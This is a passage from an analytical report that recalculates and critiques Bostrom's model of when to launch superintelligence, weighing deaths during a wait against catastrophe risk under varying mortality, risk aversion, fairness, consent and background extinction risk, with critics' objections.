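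One critic on the forum complained that the paper takes the viewpoint of a "60+ year old with cancer and no family". The critic mainly objected that the paper neglects other routes to longer life, but the description also fits the paper's hazard rate fairly well, since a 2.5% yearly risk of death is roughly that of a person in their early seventies in a rich country.

Replacing 2.5% with 0.76% gives the break-even rates for a wait of about a year (all calculated here, without discounting).

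| Catastrophe probability now | Constant hazard of 2.5% | Actual death rate of 0.76% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.30 | 0.65 |
| 20% | 1.93 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 1.18 | 0.31 |
| 80% | 0.43 | 0.08 |

At 20% risk, safety work now has to remove a little under 3% of the remaining risk in a year to justify waiting, compared with more than 9% under the constant hazard. At that level of risk, the correction lowers every break-even rate by about 1.4 percentage points, whatever the discount rate and quality weights. With 3% discounting and equal quality, this puts the break-even rate just below zero, so waiting a year would be worthwhile even without any safety progress. The same is true without discounting if success adds only 20 years of life.

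With 3% discounting and life ten times as good, the corrected rate is still 2.7 points, but only 0.6 of those points come from deaths during the wait and the other 2.1 come from impatience to reach the better life. Anyone who argues for haste on the grounds that 170,000 people die every day is therefore relying on the smaller part of the calculation.

Over a wait of several years, the death rate of a fixed group rises as its members age. Children born during the wait keep the death rate of the whole population low, but the person-affecting view excludes them. In the example where everyone dies at 80, the group loses 1.25% of its members in the first year. After 40 years, its youngest members are 40, and it loses 2.5% of the survivors in the next year.

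A mortality curve fitted for this report shows roughly what this means for the real population. Annual mortality starts at 0.76% and rises by about 3.7% of its level each year, which gives an average remaining life of 40 years, the same as Bostrom's. Although the curve is an illustration rather than a life table, it has the right starting rate and average remaining life.

| Length of wait | Share who have died, constant hazard | Share who have died, rising hazard |
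|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| 5 years | 12% | 4% |
| 10 years | 22% | 9% |
| 20 years | 39% | 20% |
| 30 years | 53% | 34% |
| 40 years | 63% | 50% |

On this curve, the group's death rate reaches 2.5% only after about 32 years. Total deaths reach the constant-hazard figure after about 56 years, and for longer waits the constant hazard understates the loss.

This lengthens most of the best waits. With progress of 10% a year and no discounting, the best wait from a starting risk of 20% grows from eight months to a little over eight years, so the risk at launch is about 8% instead of 18.6%. The best wait grows from 9.4 years to about 15 from a starting risk of 50%, and from 13.8 years to about 18 from 80%. From 5%, launching at once is still best (all calculated for this report). With the constant hazard, no steady rate of progress could justify waiting more than 3.3 years from a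 starting risk of 20%. That limit came from the model's age structure, and a more realistic age structure removes it.

Waiting also adds more life than it did under the constant hazard. In the 20% case, waiting the optimal time raises the average remaining life from 1,120 years to about 1,200, compared with a gain of less than one year under the constant hazard.

A rising hazard also gives some support to the commenter who suspected an infinite regress, although the postponements do end. Planners who rerun the model each year always get the same launch date if hazards are constant, but with realistic ages the date moves later because each rerun adds newborns and so starts again from a low death rate. In the 20% case, the planners would first choose to launch in a little over eight years, then keep postponing until the risk reached about 6%, about 11 years from the start (calculated here,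 assuming the population's death rate stays at 0.76%).

The correction partly reverses the earlier result about slow rollouts, which usually weaken the case for haste but here modestly strengthen it. If treatment follows ten years after launch, the people who miss it because of a year's delay are those who die in the year before it arrives. By then the group is ten years older and its death rate is higher. At 20% risk, a ten-year lag raises the break-even rate from 0.54 to about 0.8 points (calculated here, without discounting).

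### If medicine improves before launch

All of these figures rest on the assumption that medicine does not improve before the launch. Any improvement would reduce the loss from waiting. If better medicine cut the current death rate by a quarter, the break-even rate for a one-year wait at 20% risk would fall from 0.54 points to 0.38 (calculated here).

A cure for ageing would matter far more, and Bostrom points out that people could act on the prospect of one before it arrived. He supposes that everyone becomes confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. Launching in 50 years might then make sense, because most people could expect to live that long. They would face five years of ordinary mortality and 45 years at a tenth of that rate, which is about the same risk of death as in nine and a half ordinary years.

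In the basic model, the prospect of much lower death rates can greatly lengthen the best wait before launch. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 5% a year, the best wait is normally about nine years, and the risk at launch is then 32%. If death rates were certain to fall by 90% after five years, the best wait would be about 53 years and the risk at launch about 3% (calculated here, with Bostrom's constant hazard). A break-even rate for the coming year would not reflect this, because nothing about that year has changed and the benefit comes from being able to wait through the decades after it.

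The probability of such a breakthrough without superintelligence is therefore one of the most important numbers in the problem, and Bostrom does not estimate it. A commenter on the forum version made this criticism at length. The paper has eight detailed scenarios for safety progress, but it treats longer life by other means only as a variation on the main results. Bostrom replied with remarks on longevity research, apologising that they contained "nothing numerical". He thought that progress in the field had been slow and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He counted this as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible, when the available AI would be most useful to medical researchers.

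In the paper, he doubts that such systems would cut mortality quickly, because new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then reach billions of people. His doubt is reasonable, but the same obstacles would exist the day after a launch, when his model lets mortality fall at once to the level of a healthy 20-year-old. The comment under *The Costs of Caution* gives some reasons why more capable AI might overcome them. Such AI might find ways to verify that a drug works without human trials, and regulators might then change their rules, or patients might buy the drug in countries that already allowed it. A vast supply of expert labour could also improve every step of manufacturing and distribution. These are only possibilities, and they don't obviously require superintelligence. If less capable systems could do some of this work, people could have part of the benefit while they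 waited.

Optimism about AI and medicine can therefore support either waiting or launching soon. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If so, delaying superintelligence would seem harmful if the cures depend on it, but would do little harm if much weaker systems could produce them. Another commenter on Bostrom's paper similarly argued that superintelligence is not the only way to get ambitious benefits from AI.

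Some readers also raised cryonics, the preservation of people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. If it worked, people preserved during the wait could still benefit from a successful launch. If half of those who died were preserved and a superintelligence could revive everyone preserved, the break-even rate for a one-year wait at 20% risk would fall from 0.54 points to 0.23 (calculated here). Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics would lengthen the best wait, and thought there was a decent chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough. But hardly anyone signs up, and he considered the social obstacles formidable.

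There could still be a reason to launch even if nobody died of ordinary causes before or after launch. The formula would then reduce to ρ × (1 − P − q0/q1). At 20% risk and 3% discounting, the break-even rate would be negative if life after launch were no better than life now, 0.9 points a year if it were twice as good, and 2.1 points a year if it were ten times as good (calculated here).

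## Risk aversion, fairness and who bears the risk

Apart from discounting, the calculations so far treat a life of 1,400 years as 35 times as valuable as one of 40 years. Bostrom doubts that most people see it this way. He imagines a coin flip in which heads doubles a person's remaining lifespan and tails kills them immediately. For someone with 40 years left, the flip gives an average of 40 years, the same as refusing it, so a person who cared only about the average would accept it for any bonus, however small. He expects few people would accept, even if heads also brought $10,000 or an extra year of life.

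### When extra years count for less

One explanation for refusing is that an extra year adds less value the more years a person already has. To model this, Bostrom replaces the number of years, x, with a utility,

u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1−γ),

and looks for the launch date with the highest average utility. Here x is the remaining years of life after discounting and adjusting for quality, and γ sets how quickly extra years lose value. If γ is zero, they don't lose any. At his main value of 0.26, doubling a person's remaining life makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, so the person would accept the flip only if heads came up at least 60% of the time (calculated here).

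The 0.26 comes from health economics, where researchers typically find that the value of a life is proportional to its length in years raised to a power between 0.65 and 0.85. Bostrom sets γ to one minus this power, taking 0.74 as his medium case. The table shows the effect of each value of γ, with 3% discounting and life after launch twice as good. The best waits are Bostrom's, and the other figures are calculated here.

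| γ | Chance of heads needed to accept the flip | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Fall in risk needed to justify a year's wait, from 20% | Best wait from 20% risk, with 10% progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 72% | 2.9 points | Now |
| 0.15 | 55% | 66% | 2.2 points | 1.8 months |
| 0.26 | 60% | 61% | 1.5 points | 1.1 years |
| 0.35 | 64% | 56% | 0.8 points | 1.9 years |

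Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion "does not radically alter the overall picture". That is fair for most of his waiting times. With progress of 10% a year, a risk-aversion parameter (γ) of 0.26 lengthens the best wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years if the risk starts at 50%, and from 11.1 to 12.5 years if it starts at 80%. But risk aversion has a much larger effect on the break-even rate, which is how much the risk must fall to justify waiting a year. At 20% risk, this rate is almost half lower at his medium value of γ and nearly three quarters lower at his high value.

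Risk aversion also lowers the risk at launch, though not by much. With progress of 10% a year and a starting risk of 50%, risk-neutral people launch when the risk reaches 25%, while people with a γ of 0.26 wait until it reaches 20.6%. If the risk starts at 99%, people with the same γ launch at 21.6%. Under risk aversion, the risk at launch depends slightly on the starting risk because people who have waited longer have already lived more years, so one further year adds less to the value of a life that a catastrophe cuts short.

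This still implies a fairly high tolerance for risk. With a starting risk of 80% and progress of 1% a year, the population modelled as risk-averse waits 32 years and then accepts a launch with a 58% chance of killing everyone. A person with 40 years left and a γ of 0.26 would also accept a fair coin flip between immediate death and 102 more years of life (calculated here, without discounting). Anyone who would refuse that flip is more cautious than the model assumes. However, the estimates from health economics may already include some impatience, since people who discount later years will also value a long life less than in proportion to its length. Applying the curve after discounting at 3% could then count the same impatience twice.

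### Waits of a few days

In Bostrom's risk-averse results, when safety work removes only 0.1% of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is 3.1 days at a starting risk of 20% and 1.9 years at 50%. Safety hardly improves in three days at that pace, so something else must justify the wait.

In Bostrom's model, a short wait is always better than an immediate launch, whatever happens to safety, because it guarantees everyone a little more life before a possible catastrophe. The model counts utility from the moment of decision, so a person killed by an immediate launch has zero years, and the utility curve is infinitely steep at zero. The first day of extra life is worth 4.6 times as much as an average day in the first year, and the first hour is worth more than 10 times as much as an average hour. Without any safety progress, the formula gives a wait of 1.7 years at 50% risk, three days at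 20% and 11 minutes at 5% (all calculated here). The entry in Bostrom's table for all three cases is to launch as soon as possible, which doesn't match his formula.

The choice of starting point affects more than these oddities. A 30-year-old who dies today has had 30 years of life, not zero. If the utility function counts those years too, the fall needed to justify a year's wait at 20% risk is 2.5 points rather than 1.5, and launching at once is again best with progress of 10% a year (calculated here). Bostrom tests a second function,

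u(x) = (1 − e^(−κx)) / κ,

which is not infinitely steep at zero. He sets κ at 0.004 to match the first function's risk aversion at 65 discounted, quality-adjusted years, roughly the value of a successful launch. With this function, the waits of 3.1 days, 1.9 years and 1.1 years all become "launch asap". He prefers the first function because it usually fits the health data better. The second is close to neutral about risk over ordinary lifespans. A person with 40 years left would accept the coin flip with a 54% chance of heads (calculated here), so it is hardly a better model of people who refuse.

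The model also applies risk aversion only to deaths from a catastrophe. It averages over deaths from ordinary causes before applying the utility function, so an ordinary death during the wait counts as a small loss shared by everyone. But people who fear an early death have some reason to fear waiting as well as launching. If the function were applied to each person's own lifespan, catastrophe risk would have to fall by about 2.0 percentage points, rather than 1.5, to justify a year's wait at 20% risk (calculated here).

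### How the threshold differs between people

Individual break-even rates can differ greatly from the average. The table shows rates for people with different numbers of years left to live, calculated for this report using the basic model without discounting or risk aversion.

| Average years left | Break-even rate at 20% risk, in points per year | Risk bar with 10% progress | Best wait from 50% risk with 10% progress |
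|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.9 | 48% | 4 months |
| 20 | 3.9 | 32% | 4.3 years |
| 40 | 1.9 | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 60 | 1.3 | 13% | 12.7 years |

If the risk of catastrophe is 20% and falling by 3 percentage points a year, someone with 60 years left to live gains from waiting, while someone with 10 years left loses.

Assuming a constant mortality hazard exaggerates how soon the oldest and youngest people in the table will die. An 80-year-old in a rich country has about 10 years left on average but only about a 5% chance of dying in the next year, so the break-even rate for a short wait is roughly 4 points. A healthy 20-year-old there has about 60 years left and a break-even rate of about zero.

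People also differ in how much launch might improve their lives. With 3% discounting and 20% risk, the break-even rate is 10.1 points for someone with 10 years left whose life would be ten times as good after launch, and 2.2 points for someone with 60 years left whose life would be twice as good (calculated here).

Bostrom notes that people's stated preferences need not match these differences. The old and the young may disagree about how dangerous a launch would be, and some people have personal reasons to hurry, such as profit or glory. He leaves out how the gains would be shared, though he accepts that the people who carry out the launch and citizens of the leading country might gain disproportionately. A catastrophe would also kill people who had no part in the decision and little prospect of sharing the profits.

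Many people care about relatives as well as themselves. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but her grandchildren might want an earlier one for hers. Bostrom thinks these concerns roughly cancel out. In the basic model, if a person with 10 years left and a person with 60 gave each other's interests the same weight as their own, both would have a break-even rate of 4.6 points at 20% risk, the average of their separate rates (calculated here).

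### The prioritarian case for an earlier launch

Bostrom argues that fairness favours a launch earlier than these averages suggest. People who are old, ill, poor or miserable tend to do better with an early launch, because they are less able to wait or have less to lose and more to gain. They are also worse off than other people today. Prioritarians give more weight to benefits for people who are worse off, so the best launch date for a prioritarian planner would be earlier.

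He gives no numbers for this, but a simple case shows how it could work. Suppose a tenth of the population has 10 years left and everyone else has 60. The average hazard is then 2.5%, as in the main model, and the break-even rate at 20% risk is 1.9 points. The break-even rate rises to 2.5 points if the interests of the people with 10 years left count double, and to 3.6 points if they count five times as much (calculated here).

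The argument depends on worse-off people having less time left. Bostrom considers the objection that poor countries have much younger populations, so their people might have more years left on average than people in rich countries. He replies that the younger population narrows the gap in remaining years but does not close it. This is doubtful, because his own rough method, life expectancy at birth minus median age, gives about 35 years for Japan (85 minus 50) and about 44 for India (72 minus 28). Poor people do tend to die sooner than rich people of the same age, and a better life after launch might matter more to them, but comparing whole countries doesn't clearly support his argument.

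He also judges how badly off each person is by how they would fare without superintelligence. A prioritarian could instead look at how people fare after the launch. A catastrophe would leave today's children with some of the shortest lives of anyone now living, while a success would give centuries of extra life to people who were already doing very well. Extra weight for the worst off would then work like a higher γ and favour waiting. Whether prioritarianism favours an earlier or later launch therefore depends on which situation one judges people by.

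### Four ways to count lifespan as an advantage

The direction also depends on whether a long life makes a person better off, and on which years count. Bostrom considers four answers.

| What makes a person better off | Who gets extra weight | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| More years still to come | Mostly the old and the sick | Earlier |
| More years already lived | The young | Later |
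| A longer life in total | In rich countries, mostly older people | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| Reaching about 70, with little value in years after that (the "full cup" view) | The young | Much later |

He argues against counting the years already lived by describing a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic condition that will kill each of them at 30. There is only one dose of a treatment that would let its recipient live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim merely because he has lived for less time. Counting total lifespan explains this, because both would otherwise die at the same age.

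It is less obvious whose total lifespan will be shortest. A centenarian has already outlived most people, while a child in a rich country may benefit from decades of medical progress. Bostrom extrapolates recent trends in rich countries and suggests that people now around 80 will have the shortest total lifespans. Far more people are younger than 80 than older, so the extra weight then goes mostly to older people. High infant mortality complicates the pattern in poor countries, and he leaves the question open there.

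If a breakthrough in life extension were coming even without superintelligence, the people who would die before it arrived would be much worse off than everyone else. Giving them priority would favour an earlier launch. But the prospect of such a breakthrough also makes it best to wait longer, so the net effect could still be a later launch.

The "full cup" view favours long waits because it gives almost no value to the extra centuries after a successful launch, while a catastrophe could stop billions of young people from reaching 70. Suppose a 30-year-old would live an average of 37 of the 40 years before 70 without superintelligence. A successful launch would raise this to only 39.4, so launching now would beat never launching only if the risk were below about 6%. If life after launch were also twice as good, the maximum risk would be 53% (calculated here).

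Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks it confuses old age with the illness, loneliness and loss of independence that now come with it. Successful medicine would remove many of these. He also cites a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two thirds of the patients would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in return for excellent health. Relatives and others who made decisions for them underestimated this reluctance, and patients still alive a year later were willing to give up even less.

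This is good evidence against the view that life after 70 has little value, but it doesn't show that a second or third century would be worth as much as the first 70 years. It also doesn't refute the "fair innings" view in medical ethics, which says that people who die young have missed their fair share of life and so have a stronger claim to treatment. Bostrom treats this as a separate view because a fair share depends on how long people normally live, and would rise if they normally lived to 500. Someone who enjoys being 90 can still believe that a launch that kills them and a 20-year-old is more unfair to the 20-year-old.

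### If P is the share of people killed

Bostrom writes in a footnote that P could more generally be the expected share of the population that a launch kills, rather than the chance that it kills everyone. A commenter on the forum version objected to the whole approach, pointing out that the simple comparison between launching now and never launching would then approve of killing almost 97% of people for certain if the rest gained 1,400 years. The commenter found this horrible and argued that the original gamble is even worse, because humanity can recover if 3% of people survive, but the gamble has a 97% chance of killing everyone.

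Bostrom replied that he had never meant 97% as an acceptable level of risk, and that his later models include some factors that the simple one omits. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected outcomes are the same. A lottery would also leave survivors and victims with radically unequal lives, which matters to people who care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

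The commenter replied that the same problem arises in the later models at lower risks. In the risk-averse version, with a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, launching at the best time still carries a 17.9% risk. That percentage of the world's population is about 1.5 billion people (calculated here).

Bostrom's replies show a difference between the two cases, but "allowing technology to progress" is a mild description of a launch that someone chooses. A stronger defence of the gamble would be that everyone faces the same danger and expects to gain. Differences between people weaken this defence, because a launch at 17.9% can raise the average even though a young, healthy person would do better to wait.

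### Consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that the paper does not mention consent, which he thinks suggests "a shockingly elitist mindset". He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban and might be asking too much. But he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone takes such a risk.

In his reply about the surgery comparison, Bostrom said that one can analyse a choice without settling who should make it. Someone planning a launch can't use that point to answer Haggstrom's demand. Bostrom also expected that the people and institutions that decide may not be very legitimate, and that the useful question may be how others can influence them.

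A majority might also choose differently from a planner who maximises the average. Because deaths cluster in old age, the typical person's chance of dying during a short wait is much lower than the average. Worldwide, a 30-year-old has roughly a 0.2% chance of dying in the next year. At a catastrophe risk of 20%, the 30-year-old's break-even rate for a short wait is therefore about 0.1 points, compared with 0.54 for the average (calculated here, without discounting). If people voted only on their own lifespans, most would want to keep waiting even if safety progress were slow, at least until they were older.

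Haggstrom doubts that people think about their lives this way. He expects that most people, if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would reject the question rather than name 95%, 20% or even 1%. With everyone's life at stake, he considers it unacceptably paternalistic to reply that they are confused about their real interests. He cites no survey, so his expectation is a guess about public opinion, though a plausible one. The coin flip rests on a similar guess, and the model's risk aversion is too weak to reflect either.

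### A narrow calculation as policy advice

Haggstrom also thinks the restriction to people now alive works as a "deniability clause", because Bostrom could disown any reckless conclusion as merely what the person-affecting view implies, while readers took it as advice. The thought of policymakers reading the paper gives Haggstrom nightmares. Another critic, on the forum, predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison and the slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth" to support acceleration, then defend only the narrow calculation when challenged.

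Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. He said the same was true of much of his other work, and that he was not especially good at controlling a message. A commenter replied that plenty of people would have helped him. Haggstrom goes too far in calling the results policy recommendations, since the paper denies that they are. But the denial is less convincing because the paper's conclusions also call surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence without repeating that this depends on whose interests count. The economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted Bostrom's abstract when it introduced the paper in February 2026, and the abstract does state the person-affecting restriction in its second sentence.

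### Whether the person-affecting view is selfish

The most heated argument on the forum was about the person-affecting view. One commenter compared it to the outlook of a sociopath who would harm anyone to avoid death. The commenter argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom answered that governments already act on a narrower view, since they care little about foreigners and leave debt to future generations. The commenter replied, citing climate policy and nuclear waste storage, that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

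Other readers defended the view. One said that the billions who would lose by a delay "are not abstractions" and include the readers' own parents. This commenter argued that if 10^23 possible future people each count for a significant amount, everyone now alive counts for almost nothing by comparison. The commenter admitted that their case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low. Another reader, who rejected the paper's conclusions, said that many people hold person-affecting views out of altruism, because they see helping people who exist as more important than creating new happy ones.

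They also disagreed about how much people care whether humanity survives. A defender of the person-affecting view cited falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. Many more participants found it uniquely bad when asked to consider the long-term consequences, so the survey gives some support to both sides.

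Part of this dispute is about what counts as a person's interest. Bostrom's models count years of life and their quality. Several critics replied that people now alive also want their children to have good lives and the world not to end. A person-affecting view could count those wishes without giving weight to people who don't yet exist, and the living would then lose more than their remaining years to extinction. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but said that the wish for the world not to end belongs in an analysis of how to minimise extinction risk, which he had set aside.

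## Counting future generations

Bostrom planned to cover the impersonal view in the same paper, but he wrote in the forum version that this analysis "might never get done". His earlier work and short calculations by others cover most of the missing analysis. They give much lower break-even rates, because a year of waiting harms humanity as a whole far less than it harms the people who die during it.

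### One percentage point against ten million years

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins by estimating what is lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10^13 stars. If an advanced civilisation could support ten billion people around each star, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives. A utilitarian who adds up all well-being, present and future, would therefore seem to have an overwhelming reason to speed up technology.

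He drew the opposite conclusion, because humanity would lose that entire future if it died out first. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. He wrote that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

The paper does not show how it reached this number, but the calculation is easy to reconstruct. If the future civilisation would last a billion years and be equally valuable in each of them, starting a year late loses a billionth of the total value. Raising the probability of that future by one percentage point gains a hundredth of the total, which is ten million times as much. A civilisation lasting several billion years would justify a longer delay, so the claim holds on its own assumptions.

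If cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of up to ten million years, the break-even rate is 0.0000001 points a year. At a risk of 20%, the rate is slightly lower, 0.00000008 points a year, because the launch might have failed anyway. The rate for existing people at the same risk is 1.93 points a year, about 24 million times as high (calculated here).

Humanity might not survive a wait of ten million years, so the figure is not a recommendation. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that the annual probability of human extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000. Even at 1 in 870,000 a year, the chance of surviving ten million years is only about 1 in 100,000 (calculated here). On the impersonal view, then, the main danger of waiting is that something else destroys humanity first.

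Bostrom also defined existential risk broadly, to cover any outcome that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential. Someone who counts the whole future should therefore include a lasting loss of control to a hostile system, even if billions survive it. The calculations below keep P as the chance that everyone dies, so on this view they may understate the risk.

Haggstrom calls the 2026 paper's focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most. But Bostrom had already outlined the paper's argument in the last section of *Astronomical Waste*. He argues there that a utilitarian who cares only about existing people would have to weigh deaths from old age against the risk of a catastrophe, while a total utilitarian should always choose safety over speed.

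### Extinction from other causes

Binder's 2021 model includes the danger that humanity dies out while it waits. The background extinction rate, μ, is the yearly chance that this happens through nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or anything else apart from the launch. A successful launch ends all such dangers and a failed one kills everyone. The only goal is to maximise the chance of ending up with a success, which for a launch t years from now is

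S(t) = e^(−μt) × (1 − P(t)).

The first factor is the chance that humanity survives the wait, and the second is the chance that the launch then succeeds. The derivative is

S′(t) = e^(−μt) × [−P′ − μ × (1 − P)],

so waiting pays as long as

−P′ > μ × (1 − P).

This condition is almost the same as the one for existing people, except that humanity's yearly chance of dying out replaces a person's yearly chance of dying. The small benefit of the year lived while waiting also drops out, because one year is negligible compared with the whole future. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) also treats Binder's and Bostrom's results as the same condition, which weighs gains in safety against exposure to danger.

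In Binder's example, the background risk μ is 0.1% a year. At a catastrophe risk of 20%, this makes the break-even rate 0.08 points a year. Cutting the catastrophe risk from 20% to 19% then justifies a delay of about 12 years, whereas without the background risk it would justify more than ten million (calculated here).

If the risk of a launch falls by 10% of its level each year, the risk bar is μ/(μ + r), or about 1%, compared with 18.6% when only existing people count. Starting from a 20% risk, humanity would wait about 29 years rather than eight months, and its chance of success would rise from 80% to 96%. Under the constant mortality hazard, just over half the people alive today would die during that wait, and their average remaining life would fall from 1,120 years to about 690. With realistic ages, about a third of them would die (all calculated here). The longer wait would therefore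 give up hundreds of years of expected life per living person to raise humanity's chance of survival by 16 percentage points.

Because 1 − P can never exceed one, waiting is always worthwhile while the risk is falling faster than μ, whatever its size. But if the background danger never goes away, humanity should eventually launch even at a terrible risk, because it would otherwise certainly die out. The model also limits how long waiting can be worthwhile. With a starting risk of 20%, perfect safety would raise the chance of success from 80% to 100%, but a background danger of 0.1% a year would cancel that gain after 223 years. With a starting risk of 50%, the limit is 693 years (calculated here).

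Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. By this report's calculation, with the same background danger, the acceptable risk reaches 3% if safety progress slows to a little over 3% a year.

### Launches by selfish actors

Binder points out that most decision-makers care more about their own survival, or that of their ideals or descendants, than about humanity's. A government would use a higher μ because a war could destroy it without driving humanity extinct. If it put its own yearly risk at 1%, it would launch at a catastrophe risk of 8.7% instead of 0.9%, given progress of 10% a year (calculated here). Using a single person's 2.5% yearly chance of dying raises the threshold back to about 19%.

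Binder uses this to warn about sharing safety techniques. If the risk is 12%, neither the government nor a planner acting for humanity would launch. If someone then publishes a technique that cuts the risk to 7%, the government would launch, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk was about 1%.

This does not show that publishing was a mistake. With steady progress, the government would have reached its bar in about three years anyway and launched at 8.7%, which is worse than 7% (calculated here). Publishing raises total risk only if something would otherwise have prevented that launch. For example, a more careful developer might have kept the technique private and launched a much safer system first.

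### How large the background risk is

The result depends heavily on μ, which nobody has measured. In an early calculation, Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on global catastrophic risks, instead asked how much more dangerous arriving a year earlier would have to make AI to cancel the benefit of ending other dangers a year earlier.

The inputs came from a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. The median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, with 5 percentage points from AI. Spreading the other 14 points evenly from 2015 to 2100 gives 0.16 points a year. If AI arrived a year sooner, its risk would have to rise from 5% to about 5.16%, a relative increase of 3.3%, to cancel the benefit of avoiding a year of the other risks.

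Open Philanthropy gives an example in which 20 more years of research would reduce the risk from AI from 5% to 2.5%. The risk would fall by an average of 0.125 percentage points a year, less than the break-even rate of 0.16, so an earlier arrival would be safer overall. But the answer depends on when the progress comes. If research removed a constant share of the remaining risk each year, it would remove 0.17 points in the first year and about 0.09 in the last (calculated here). Waiting would then be barely worthwhile at first and clearly not later.

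The post expresses little confidence in the survey's numbers and notes that dangers from future technology won't be spread evenly over the century. If advanced AI would arrive in 2050 and dangerous nanotechnology in 2060, bringing AI forward to 2049 would not reduce the danger from nanotechnology. The relevant μ is the danger during the extra year of waiting, which may be far from the century's average.

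McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, used a much lower background risk. He took his figures from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, in which Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 per century and gives the same figure for climate change. The total is about 0.003% a year once other state risks are included, meaning risks that build up with time spent in a vulnerable situation. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would carry a 50% risk and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. He concluded that a year's delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added.

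Binder's 0.1% a year is more than 30 times McAleese's state risk, mostly because the two numbers include different dangers. McAleese separately considers step risks, which come from passing through particular transitions, such as the arrival of synthetic biology. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers, apart from AI, add up to about 8% this century. Spread evenly, that is 0.09% a year (calculated here), close to Binder's assumption. So 0.1% is a reasonable reading of Ord's guesses if it is meant to include future technologies, but is otherwise far too high.

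McAleese argues that hastening superintelligence might lower the total risk if these other step risks add up to more than the risk from AI. But the comparison should be between how much each danger changes during a year of waiting. On his numbers, the risk from AI changes by one percentage point and all the other risks together by less than a tenth of a point. At a 50% risk from AI, the other dangers would have to be more than 20 times as large for a year's delay to do harm (calculated here). They could reach that level for a few years if a dangerous technology arrived suddenly, but the century's total gives no reason to expect this in any particular year.

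The least well-supported number is the yearly fall of one percentage point in risk. A reviewer of McAleese's project objected that McAleese had not really argued for a linear decline, although it was the core of his case. The reviewer would have been very surprised if going from 50% to 49% took about as long as going from 2% to 1%, unless the number of researchers grew exponentially. McAleese replied that he had expected more researchers and more relevant research to cancel out diminishing returns, but conceded that he might have underestimated how much returns diminish.

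The objection is sound, but it supports a longer wait. With a linear decline, the risk reaches zero after 50 years and the wait ends. If research removes 2% of the remaining risk each year, the risk still falls by one percentage point in the first year, but the best wait is about 120 years with a background risk of 0.09% and nearly 290 with 0.003% (calculated here). The reviewer also questioned whether an aligned superintelligence would remove all other extinction risk. That question matters more for whether to hurry. If it removed only half of Binder's background risk, the break-even rate at a 20% catastrophe risk would fall from 0.08 percentage points to 0.03 (calculated here), because an early success would protect humanity less.

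### Whether slower progress is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) seem to contradict all this in the newest version of *Existential Risk and Growth*. They argue that the rate of technological growth that minimises total existential risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat technology as a path through a series of levels, each with its own yearly risk. The total risk is the sum of each level's yearly risk multiplied by the years spent there. Suppose the world must spend 50 years in a period when people can engineer pathogens but have no good defences, with an extinction risk of 0.1% a year. The risk adds up to about 5%, and moving through the period twice as fast halves it (calculated here). A world that stopped halfway would face the yearly risk forever. In the 2024 version,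 they imagine sending the world back to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might fall, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs again, and enough repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

Growth can also lower the danger by making people richer. As incomes rise, people value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so a sensible government spends more on safety. The danger may therefore rise at first and later fall, as some kinds of pollution have.

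Some dangers, such as that of launching superintelligence, come from making an advance rather than from living with it. According to a passage from the new version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog article, merely running such experiments sooner doesn't change their total risk. Faster growth adds risk if the danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. Even then, the safest growth rate is above zero as long as the existing state of the world carries any danger.

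Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model differs from Binder's in its assumption about what makes the world safer. In their model, safety depends on how far technology and wealth have advanced, so time without progress does not reduce risk. Binder assumes that P falls over time, whether or not anything else advances. If the danger of a launch depended only on the level of technology, halting all progress would leave P unchanged, and Binder's condition would also favour launching at once.

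An example in the 2024 version shows how much this matters. The yearly danger is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and dividing by (1 + t)² represents safety policies and tools that improve with time, independently of technology. If A grows as (1 + t)^k with k below 1, the total danger over all time is finite and humanity may survive. If acceleration pushes k above 1, the total is infinite and humanity is certain to die out. The example uses a premise close to Binder's.

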